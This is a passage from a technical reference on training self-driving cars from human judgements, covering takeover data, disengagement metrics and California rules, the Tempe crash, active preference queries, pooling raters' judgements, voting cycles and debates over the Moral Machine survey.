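*Improving While Deployed*, which Ren, Zeng and colleagues published in 2026, addresses both late and needless takeovers. The data are 11,162 takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars log 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after each takeover. Navigation accounts for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes 33.5% and avoiding obstacles 22.3%. Ten times a second, the policy generates 32 possible six-second plans and follows the beginning of the one it ranks highest.

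The method has four steps.

1. For each frame, a program collects 134 candidate paths: the car's 32 plans, three random variants of each, the recorded path, and five copies of the recorded path that begin the driver's correction 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds earlier.
2. A scorer learns to rank the candidates. In ordinary driving it learns to favour the candidate closest to the recording. In the six seconds before a takeover, it learns mainly to mark the recorded path down.
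3. Within those six seconds, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target if it wins by more than 0.1. All other targets stay as they were.
4. The planning part of the driving network trains on the resulting targets.

The penalty for the recorded path in step 2 is

L = ln(1 + e^(s − a))

where s is its score and a is a form of average over the other candidates' scores. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the alternatives as the winner, although no person ever compared them with the recording. A takeover shows that the driver rejected what the car was doing, but the car never carried out the other 31 plans, so nobody knows whether the driver would have accepted them.

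The van example shows what the earlier corrections can and can't do. These are the five copies for the frame at −1.5 seconds, when the van is 25 metres away.

| Correction moved earlier by | What the copy does | Stops short of the van by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Brakes after 1 s | 7 m |
| 1.0 s | Brakes after 0.5 s | 12 m |
| 1.5 s | Brakes at once | 17 m |
| 2.0 s | Starts at 6.9 m/s, already braking | 21 m |
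| 2.5 s | Starts at 3.75 m/s, already braking | Rejected |

Moving the correction changes when the braking starts but not how hard it is. The copy that reacts at the right moment brakes hard and stops much too far from the van. The copy with a two-second shift starts at a speed that doesn't match the car's. The program keeps this copy because it allows a mismatch of up to 5 m/s, but it replaces the last copy with a random variation of the recording. The table doesn't contain the gentle stop that a good driver would make. That stop has to come from the car's own plans or their variants, and the scorer has to rate it highly.

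Ren and colleagues tested the result in scenes reconstructed from takeover logs held out of training. The table shows the number of scenes passed, calculated from their percentages.

| Scene | Total | Deployed model | Plain imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
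| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Plain imitation helped overall but did slightly worse than the deployed model at cut-ins and at passing obstacles. The full method did better in every category. The improved car still failed almost half the time at passing an obstacle, the situation closest to the cyclist scene.

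Ren and colleagues also tested the method with parts left out, on slightly different sets of valid scenes. Without the random variants, the success rate fell to 73.23%, below plain imitation, so moving corrections earlier is not enough alone. With the variants but only the half-second shift, it was 75.25%. Adding shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds raised it to 75.93%, and adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%. This last increase may mean that drivers are often about two seconds late, but the paper gives a single figure for each setting, so some of the increase could be chance.

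The restrictions in step 3 also helped. The full method replaced about 34% of the targets in the six-second windows. Removing the restrictions let any higher-scoring candidate replace the recording during autonomous driving, which raised the share to 78% and lowered success by two points.

The scorer is imprecise. On expert driving without takeovers, it picked the candidate closest to the expert's path only 12% of the time. Its choices were 1.56 metres from that path on average, compared with 0.33 metres for the closest candidates and 5 metres for random choices. None of the tests had people judge whether the replacement targets were better than the recordings.

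The closed-loop test is also limited because the other traffic only repeats its logged movements, so a driver behind the car can't respond if the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording. The reported checks cover collisions, kerbs and whether the plan is valid, so a car that misses its turning might still pass, even though navigation was the most common reason drivers took over.

All 587 scenes come from drives in which a person took over, yet the deployed model passed 71% of them before it was improved. Many of those takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash. Some will have been needless, and others made for good reasons that the checks don't cover.

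### Safety drivers and the Tempe crash

All these methods depend on someone noticing the mistake. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* for the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules on self-driving cars, a test driver has to monitor the road, the vehicle and the driving system, and be able to take over immediately.

Watching for mistakes gets harder as the car drives better. In 2019 Waymo's test cars in California averaged 13,219 miles between takeovers, according to Claims Journal (2020). At 25 miles per hour that is 529 hours, or 13 working weeks in which the driver has nothing to correct. People are poor at this kind of watching. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

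In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Because of false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard and relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.

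The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

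Inattention also damages the training data. When a driver misses an error and doesn't take over, the error looks like good driving in the log. Ren and colleagues' scorer learns from stretches without a takeover as examples to follow, so its standard for good driving includes the errors that drivers missed.

### Why miles per disengagement is a poor score

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving. For years, anyone could use California's annual reports to calculate a company's test miles per disengagement. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement, slightly more than the 12,221 averaged by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. Claims Journal noted at the time that the companies themselves questioned the value of the data.

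A car's miles per disengagement depend partly on when its drivers are told to take over. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. Drivers told to step in at the first doubt take over 100 times and catch all ten, so the car scores 1,000 miles per disengagement. With the same software, drivers told to wait take over eight times, which raises the score to 12,500 but leaves two dangerous mistakes uncorrected. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that learn, warns that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording what the policy proposed, what the machine did and how the episode ended.

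The score also depends on the roads, so a company can raise it by moving its tests from a city centre to quiet suburbs. The most mature systems are largely missing from the count because California never required disengagement reports for driving under a deployment permit. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the figures for the year to November 2025, warns that they are not meant for comparing companies.

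California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April that drop disengagement reports. The department said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures. The new rules instead require data on system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles driven, and expand collision reporting.

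The last public draft of the rules, which the California DMV (2026) issued in January, requires companies testing with a driver to report monthly each time the driver took over because of a system failure. Reporting would start 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the count ran from the day of adoption. The department defines a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A nervous driver's takeover no longer counts under this definition, but the van example is less clear, because the sensors and software might all be working as designed while the plan is bad.

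The hard-braking reports wouldn't include the van example either, because the person braked. Those reports cover braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.

The new rules still require a company to test cars and other light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver on board before it can test them without one. At Waymo's 2019 rate, that distance would produce about four disengagements, far too few to give a reliable score or train a policy.

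## Choosing which scenes and questions to put to people

In 2019, Waymo's safety drivers supervised about 529 hours of driving for each takeover. Raters watching randomly chosen recordings would also spend most of their time on driving that needs no judgement. A developer who can pay for a fixed number of hours learns far more from them by choosing which scenes people see and which questions they answer.

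### Finding rare scenes

To build Waymo's rare-scene dataset, WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues searched the company's driving logs with automatic rules. The rules use labels that software attached to the recordings, such as the positions and predicted movements of other road users. One rule selects scenes in which a vehicle cuts aggressively into the car's lane from a neighbouring lane. The researchers also used Gemini to search for unusual objects.

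They used 6,391,012 miles of recent logs to measure the effect of the search. The last column assumes an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

| Stage | Miles left | Share | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logs | 6,391,012 | 100% | 255,640 hours |
| After the automatic rules | 6,888 | 0.11% | 276 hours |
| After human review | about 2,066 | 0.03% | 83 hours |

At 40 hours a week, one person would need about 123 years to watch all the logs, but only seven weeks to watch the parts the rules selected. Reviewers kept about 30% of what they watched, so they had to watch roughly 67 seconds for each 20-second scene in the final set. Without the rules, they would have had to watch 17 hours per scene.

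### Scenes that the filter leaves out

The 30% figure measures how often the rules were right about the miles they selected, not how often they missed rare situations in the 6,384,124 miles they rejected. If one rejected mile in 3,000 also contained a rare situation, the rules missed about 2,100 such miles, more than the reviewers kept. The 0.03% figure is the share that the search found, although Xu and colleagues present it as the frequency of such situations in daily driving.

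Some of the gaps are predictable. If the labelling software never detected a pedestrian in dark clothing, a rule about pedestrians can't select the scene, even though reviewers need to see it. The rules also cover only what their designers thought of. The cyclist rules select riders losing control and groups of riders, so they would miss the lone cyclist from the beginning of this reference, though a rule about overtaking on narrow roads might select that scene. A car that follows every cyclist slightly too closely would rarely trigger a rule for unusual events, because it makes the same mistake on ordinary days.

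Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the scenes for rarity, and WOD-E2E scored well above other driving datasets. This is some evidence that the selected scenes are unusual. But Gemini had helped to find some of them, and the test didn't cover scenes that the rules had rejected.

A developer can check for gaps in its selection rules by having people view some randomly chosen scenes that the rules rejected. At 25 miles per hour, 100 hours of these scenes cover 2,500 miles. If one mile in 3,000 is rare, they should include about six rare 20-second scenes, which might be enough to suggest a missing rule.

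### Asking the question that splits the possibilities

A developer also has to decide what to ask about a scene. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people will judge. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to comparisons of driving. The program considers a range of possible rewards instead of a single best guess, and chooses the comparison whose answer should rule out as many of them as possible.

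Suppose a developer knows that progress earns 1 point per metre, but not how much people dislike hard manoeuvres or passing close to a cyclist. Each penalty has two plausible values, which makes four candidate rewards. Waiting gains 50 metres. Passing, whether close to the cyclist or not, gains 100 metres and takes two hard manoeuvres.

| Candidate | Penalty per hard manoeuvre | Penalty for a close pass | Return: wait | Return: wide pass | Return: close pass |
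|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 90 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 40 | −60 |

The developer can ask a person to compare waiting with either a wide pass or a close pass. Candidates 1 and 2 favour the wide pass and candidates 3 and 4 favour waiting, so either answer to the wide-pass question rules out two candidates. Only candidate 1 favours the close pass over waiting, so the close-pass question would rule out three candidates if the person chose the pass. But the person would probably choose waiting, which would rule out only candidate 1. The wide-pass question is therefore the better choice.

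People make mistakes, so the program shouldn't rule out a candidate because of one answer. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that reward would have given the answer. Suppose people choose the option with the higher return 90% of the time. If all four candidates start at 25% and the person prefers the wide pass, candidates 1 and 2 rise to 45% each and candidates 3 and 4 fall to 5% each, after rescaling so the total is 100%.

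Before it asks, the program calculates how much probability each question is certain to remove, whatever the answer:

guaranteed removal = min(1 − P, P)

P is the chance of one of the two answers, averaged over the candidates, and is 0.5 for the wide-pass question. For the close-pass question, the chance that the person prefers the pass is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the guaranteed removal is 0.3. The best question by this measure has the answer that is hardest to predict.

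The real program works with a continuous range of weights for features such as speed, lane position and distance to other cars. It also generates the driving scenes, choosing the starting positions, the other car's movements and the two trajectories to compare, so it can ask about dilemmas that rarely appear in driving logs. Sadigh proved that choosing the best question at each step removes at least 95% as much of the range of possible weights as the best possible strategy, if it can ask three times as many questions. The proof does not account for errors in sampling and optimisation, and if all the available questions are poor, even the best strategy will reveal little about the weights.

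In simulated driving, the program by Sadigh and her co-authors approached the correct reward faster than methods that chose questions without active learning or didn't create new questions. They then tried the program with real people, whose driving preferences were similar.

However, this measure can give its highest possible score to a question whose answer teaches the program nothing. If both clips are identical, each answer has a 50% chance under every candidate, so the guaranteed removal is 0.5, the maximum. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) therefore uses the expected information in the answer, which subtracts the uncertainty that comes from people's mistakes. By this measure, the wide-pass question scores 0.53 bits, the close-pass question 0.41 and the identical clips zero.

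### Choosing ten questions at once

A program that chooses each question only after the previous answer keeps the person waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, found that their program needed 79 seconds to produce each driving question this way. Selecting ten at a time cut this to about 5.5 seconds per question. In tests from 2024, the corresponding times were 36 seconds and about 3 seconds.

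The ten individually most informative questions make a poor batch, because several may be nearly identical. The program starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 that would make the most informative questions. It can't check every possible set of ten from those 200, because there are about 22 million billion. One shortcut finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues got better results in most tasks with a mathematical model that favours sets of questions that are both informative and different from each other.

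Batches usually need more questions in total, because the program can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch when choosing later ones. Whether they save time depends on how long each answer takes. If a person needs 15 seconds to answer, then at the 2024 times each question takes 51 seconds when asked one at a time and 18 in a batch, so batching saves time unless it needs almost three times as many questions. If the person has to watch two 30-second clips and takes 70 seconds, batching stops saving time at about one and a half times as many questions. Batching helps more with several raters, since they can all work at once.

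Bıyık and Sadigh tested batches of questions on ten people, who each answered 150 questions about simulated driving. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible steering at a fixed speed. The researchers judged this by eye and didn't test 70 randomly chosen questions for comparison, so the study can't show how many answers the selection saved.

Eight of the ten people had much the same preferences. Of the remaining two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second accepted some collisions to keep up speed because they mistook them for near misses. Even answers to a well-chosen question can mislead if the rater can't tell whether the cars touched.

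### Asking for the reason as well

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people which of two trajectories they preferred and which feature mattered most to that choice. The second question, called a feature query, offered seven options, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The comparison provides one bit of information, and the feature query can add up to 2.8 more.

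Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a feature query, which also asked them to choose a reason for their preference. The researchers learned a reward from each set and showed the students the resulting driving in ten new situations. The students preferred the driving learned with feature queries 74% of the time. Because the study compared the methods using equal numbers of questions, it doesn't establish how much better feature queries are per minute. They are probably still better by that measure, because choosing a reason takes little time once someone has watched both clips.

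In a pilot study, people also made more consistent comparisons when they had to give a reason. When two trajectories' scores differ by 0.5, the fitted model predicts that people would choose the better one 94% of the time if they had to give a reason, and 69% if they didn't. Thinking about the reason may have helped, but when the program asked for reasons, it also chose pairs that differed in fewer ways, which are easier to compare.

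Some raters won't know why they preferred a trajectory. In a simulation with one true reward, letting people answer "I don't know" when asked for a reason raised the probability that the program gave to nearly correct rewards from 0.6 to at least 0.8. When the program also tried to predict who would skip the reason and chose its questions accordingly, that probability fell to 0.23. Feature queries also depend on a list of reasons that people understand, and a rater can't report a problem that isn't on the list.

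### Forty comparisons against three hundred

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that choosing comparisons carefully can save most of the work. The study tested this on a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The program started with 20 comparisons and chose 20 more from a pool of 280. It favoured pairs that had outcomes it couldn't predict, differed from earlier pairs, and contained two trajectories that were far apart. The last criterion avoids identical clips.

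The controller trained on 40 comparisons beat the one trained on all 300 from 101 of 200 starting positions. Adding 20 randomly chosen comparisons instead gave worse results. At 70 seconds each, 40 comparisons would take 47 minutes and 300 would take almost six hours.

But the task was to bring three masses joined by springs to rest, and no people took part. A formula supplied the preferences by choosing the trajectory that settled sooner, so the answers never contradicted each other. The count of 40 also leaves out the judgements made after each of the 20 additions, when the program trained two controllers and used the formula to keep the one that performed better from ten test positions. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that a person would have to make this choice in practice. Comparing the two controllers from every test position would add 200 comparisons and use up most of the saving.

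### Asking only when the answer could change the plan

An answer can be informative without improving the robot's choice of action. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let a robot ask for help while it works, but only if the expected value of the answer exceeds a threshold. They define this value as the expected return of the best action after the answer, minus the expected return of the best action without it.

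In the cyclist example, averaging over the four candidates gives the wide pass a return of 65, waiting 50 and the close pass 5, so without asking, the car should make the wide pass. If people answer without mistakes, the wide-pass question would lead the car either to make the wide pass, with a return of 90, or to wait, with a return of 50. The average is 70, so the question is worth 5 points more than not asking. The close-pass question is worth nothing because the wide pass remains the best choice after either answer, but it would matter on a road too narrow for a wide pass.

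In a highway simulation, this method asked fewer questions than two alternatives and still earned a higher score. One alternative asked at random, and the other asked whenever the estimated value of the best action was uncertain. People who tried the system also preferred its questions and its driving. Asking a passenger is harder in real traffic, where a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres during a five-second answer.

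### What an hour of attention buys

The budget below assumes that labour costs $30 an hour for every job, so costs differ only because the jobs take different amounts of time. It also assumes that rating a scene takes five minutes and giving a reason takes ten seconds. The 70 seconds for a comparison is close to REvolve's viewing time, and the other times are calculated from Waymo's figures at 25 miles per hour.

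| Item | Time per item | Items in 100 hours | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare scene found in unfiltered logs | 17 hours | 6 | $515 |
| Rare scene found after automatic rules | 67 seconds | 5,400 | $0.56 |
| Scene with three rated paths | 5 minutes | 1,200 | $2.50 |
| Comparison of two 30-second clips | 70 seconds | 5,100 | $0.58 |
| Comparison with a reason | 80 seconds | 4,500 | $0.67 |
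| Takeover by a safety driver | 529 hours | 0.2 | $15,900 |

At these rates, rating the 1,984 scenes in WOD-E2E's validation and test sets would cost about $5,000. The price of one takeover would pay for more than 27,000 comparisons, and the real gap is probably wider because a safety driver also needs a car. But a takeover can reveal a failure that nobody thought to ask about. Developers also need safety drivers to prevent crashes during testing, so they pay for most of their hours anyway.

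Paying raters more can be worthwhile if it buys better judgement. On a question that splits the candidates evenly, a rater who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits of information, while one who is right 80% of the time supplies 0.28. The more accurate rater is therefore worth up to 1.9 times as much per comparison.

### Another rater or a new scene

The same calculation can help a developer decide whether to show a pair of clips to a second rater. Suppose the first rater has answered the wide-pass question in favour of passing. The developer can then either repeat that question with another rater or ask the close-pass question. The table assumes that both raters want the same kind of driving and make mistakes independently.

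| Each rater's accuracy | Value of a new question | Value of a repeat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.27 bits | 0.18 bits | 1.5 |

Finding a new scene takes 67 seconds and comparing the clips takes another 70, so a question that needs a new scene takes about twice as long as having a second rater repeat an existing one. If raters are 90% accurate, the new scene is the better choice because it provides 2.5 times as much information as the repeat. If they are 80% accurate, the second rater is better. If a simulator can create a new pair of clips without extra labour, the new question is better at both accuracy levels. If each new scene takes 17 hours to find, it makes sense to have several people judge the scenes already found.

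A second rater is also useful when an answer is surprising. Suppose a well-tested reward model is 95% sure that people prefer the wide pass, and a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses waiting. The chance that the rater is right is only 32%, so the developer should get another opinion before retraining the model on that answer. Scenes in a permanent test set also need a second rater, because one wrong label can distort the score of every policy tested on it.

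## Combining the judgements of several people

Two raters may disagree about a car passing a cyclist because one of them misjudged the gap on the screen. Or they may both have seen a gap of one metre, which the rater who cycles to work finds frightening and the other finds generous. If the raters share a standard and one misjudged the gap, more raters or a better camera angle will help to correct the error. Adding raters won't remove a real difference in what people want, though it will give a more precise measure of how they are split.

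Two raters may disagree because one of them misjudged a gap or because they want different things. Developers can often tell which by giving both raters the measured gap and asking again. If they still disagree, they probably want different things. It's worth checking, because methods that correct errors will treat a minority's wishes as mistakes.

### Correcting errors

The simplest method is a majority vote. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three raters is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. But if a scene is so deceptive that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time. Raters' mistakes also aren't independent when everyone watches the same misleading camera image.

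Averaging similarly reduces random error in ratings. If one rater's scores typically miss the shared standard by 1.5 points at random, the average of nine such raters misses by about 0.5, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. Averaging doesn't remove strictness, though. If a rater who marks everything two points low scores most of one policy's clips, that policy looks worse than it is. Developers can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average from their scores before averaging across raters, provided every rater sees a similar mix of clips.

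The Elo system, which REvolve used, pools comparisons one at a time. After each vote, a driver's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K was 32 in REvolve. A policy rated 1,500 should beat one rated 1,600 about 36% of the time, so it gains 20 points if it wins and loses 12 if it doesn't. Elo doesn't account for who voted, so someone clicking at random changes the ratings as much as a careful rater does.

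In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight raters by their reliability without knowing any of the right answers.

1. For each clip, take the majority's answer as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the provisional answer is "safe", and when it is "unsafe".
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every clip, which gives reliable raters more influence.
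4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Suppose the procedure finds that two raters are right 80% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by the rater's chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong. This ratio is 4 for the more accurate raters and 1.5 for the others.

| Answer | Votes | Combined odds |
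|---|---|---|
| The pass was safe | Three raters at 60% | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4 |
| The pass was unsafe | Two raters at 80% | 4 × 4 = 16 |

If safe and unsafe passes are equally common, the probability that the pass was unsafe is 83%, so the weighting has reversed the majority vote. But the procedure also estimates how common each answer is. If 90% of passes are safe, the odds for "safe" rise ninefold to about 30, and "safe" becomes the more likely answer, at 65%. The same five votes can therefore produce different labels in ordinary driving and in a set of dangerous scenes.

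Estimating each rater's accuracy separately for safe and unsafe passes helps with lenient raters. If someone calls 95% of safe passes safe and 90% of unsafe ones safe, their "safe" vote barely changes the odds that a pass is safe, while their "unsafe" vote doubles the odds that it is unsafe.

The procedure's weakness is that it starts from the majority. If most raters don't know that a double yellow line forbids crossing, the few who do will look unreliable. Similarly, if eight of ten raters are motorists who accept a one-metre gap and two are cyclists who don't, the cyclists' complaints will count for very little, although neither cyclist has misjudged anything. A developer can guard against this by estimating reliability only on clips with a checkable answer, such as whether the car touched a line.

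### The average of two good paths

Suppose a crate lies in the middle of the road, and ten raters each draw the path they would drive. If five pass two metres to the left of its centre and five pass two metres to the right, the average of their paths runs into the crate.

A network that learns by minimising squared distance from the drawn paths makes the same mistake. For a car x metres to the side of the crate's centre, the average squared distance is

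½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

Suppose ten raters each draw a path around a crate, five passing 2 metres to the left of its centre and five passing 2 metres to the right. The mean squared error is 4 for a path straight into the crate and 8 for either good path, so training to minimise it favours the crash. More raters don't help. Even if six of the ten go left, the average path is only 0.4 metres off centre and still hits the crate. None of the raters has made an error, and they may not disagree, since each might be happy with the other side.

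The remedy is to keep the paths separate, as Waymo's RFS does by scoring a plan against several rated paths. If both swerves are rated 10 and the car is travelling at 40 km/h, a plan that follows either one scores 10 at the three-second mark, but a plan that goes straight ahead is two metres from both and scores 1 before RFS applies its minimum score.

The policy also has to keep its options separate, for example by generating many plans and choosing one, as the production system in *Improving While Deployed* does. It then has to stick to its choice, because a car that chose again between left and right ten times a second could wobble down the middle.

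### A vote without a winner

Choosing one of the original options avoids the crate, but a group may have no best option to choose. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist, and another driver is behind the car. The car can wait, move fully into the opposite lane to pass wide, or barely cross the centre line and pass close.

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, nervous about oncoming traffic | Wait | Close pass | Wide pass |
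| Cyclist, who dislikes having a car behind | Wide pass | Wait | Close pass |
| Following driver, in a hurry | Close pass | Wide pass | Wait |

The wide pass beats waiting by two votes to one, waiting beats the close pass by two to one, and the close pass beats the wide pass by two to one. Whichever option the car takes, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. In a knockout contest, the order of the votes would decide the winner, because the option left out of the first round always wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

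A single reward function can't represent the cycle, because it gives each option one number, and if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. Each option wins half of its votes, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. Squeezing past the cyclist then gets the same reward as waiting, although all three people have clear preferences.

Uneven data make this worse. Suppose 30 people compare the wide pass with waiting, 30 compare waiting with the close pass, and 90 compare the two passes, with the same two-to-one majorities as before. The best fit now scores the close pass at 0.38, waiting at 0.19 and the wide pass at 0. The close pass comes first only because three times as many people voted on the comparison it wins. A program that chooses which comparisons to ask about can easily produce uneven counts like these, and a policy trained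 on the result will learn to pass cyclists closely.

### The Moral Machine and a voting system built on it

The largest attempt to pool moral judgements about self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose who dies when a car's brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

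The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The strength of the preferences varied between three broad clusters of countries, but no personal trait, such as sex or income, reversed any preference among the 492,921 visitors who gave personal details. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the results. They point out that a German ethics commission proposed rules in 2017 that prohibit any distinction by age, and they warn of a backlash if a car that follows such rules ever sacrifices children.

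Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned 18.25 million of the comparisons from 1.3 million people into a program that makes the choice. It fits 23 weights for each voter, for features such as the number of girls in a group. It then averages everyone's weights and, in an emergency, picks the outcome with the highest score. The researchers intend it only for cases in which every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

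The averaged weights amount to a single fitted reward. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for models of this type, the common voting rules all accept the highest-scoring option, so there is no need to choose between them. But the proof applies to the averaged model, which excludes the majority cycles that can still occur among the 1.3 million voters.

Averaging weights also gives more influence to people who answer consistently. Suppose two voters choose outcome X over Y 84% of the time, a score gap of 1 in this model, and a third chooses Y 99.9% of the time, a gap of 3. Averaging the gaps puts Y ahead by a third of a point, but in an actual vote X would get 56% of the votes on average.

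In tests on 3,000 dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging rarely changes the result. These figures don't measure whether the choices are right, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to this kind of testing, which uses survey data in place of moral facts.

The individual models are also unreliable, because each voter answered only about 14 questions and the program has to fit 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, 30 answers from each of 20 voters gave the correct group choice 84.3% of the time. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) partly addresses this problem by assuming that people in a group have related values, so each person's few answers also help estimate everyone else's weights.

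Averaging people's preferences can give a minority its way less often than its share of voters would suggest, a concern behind *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 80% of voters care only about progress and 20% only about clearance to cyclists, so the averaged weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the options vary equally on both features and at random, the minority gets its way in about 16% of the cases in which the groups disagree.

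### Do the answers mean anything?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups would die. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) gave some people a third option, to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, which contradicts one of the Moral Machine's strongest findings.

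In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who designed the survey, replied that the wording had contributed to the support for equality, because the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

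The reply also reports unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most favoured equality on sex, fitness and social status, although their earlier choices had favoured the rich. They still favoured the young. Each slider started from an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, which may have led people to repeat them, but the pattern also held among those who moved the slider. The public's answer on age seems to depend on how the researcher asks. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may be fragmented and inconsistent.

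People also change their minds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. If someone does so 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same question would differ about a quarter of the time. On uncontroversial cases, people in the larger of the paper's two studies gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time.

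Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across many voters. That's plausible for random wavering, and Boerstler and colleagues didn't test whether a group's pooled answer is unstable. Adding voters doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording, which pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

Other critics think the dilemmas are irrelevant. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls them too contrived to inform engineering or policy. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car in such an emergency has too little information about the outcomes to choose between them, and that braking in a straight line is always the least risky action. Braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip, so a car that uses 80% of its grip to swerve has at most 60% left for braking. The two forces act at right angles, so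 their squares add up to the square of the total grip (0.8² + 0.6² = 1²).

*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* adds the political objection that these dilemmas treat a question needing public agreement and law as purely moral. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of preference surveys, found few results that held across the surveys. The main ones were that people prefer to save more lives and to save those who obey the law.

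In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring the dilemmas, including that they won't happen. Awad and colleagues say that society has to agree on an answer in advance, however rare the cases are. They also note that cars divide risk among people even when nobody has to die. This point is the most convincing, since a car that moves away from a cyclist moves towards oncoming traffic. But it doesn't justify the survey, which asked about deaths that were certain to happen. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm, so the data can't be used to decide how much room a car should leave.

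### Two raters and the Ethical Decision Head

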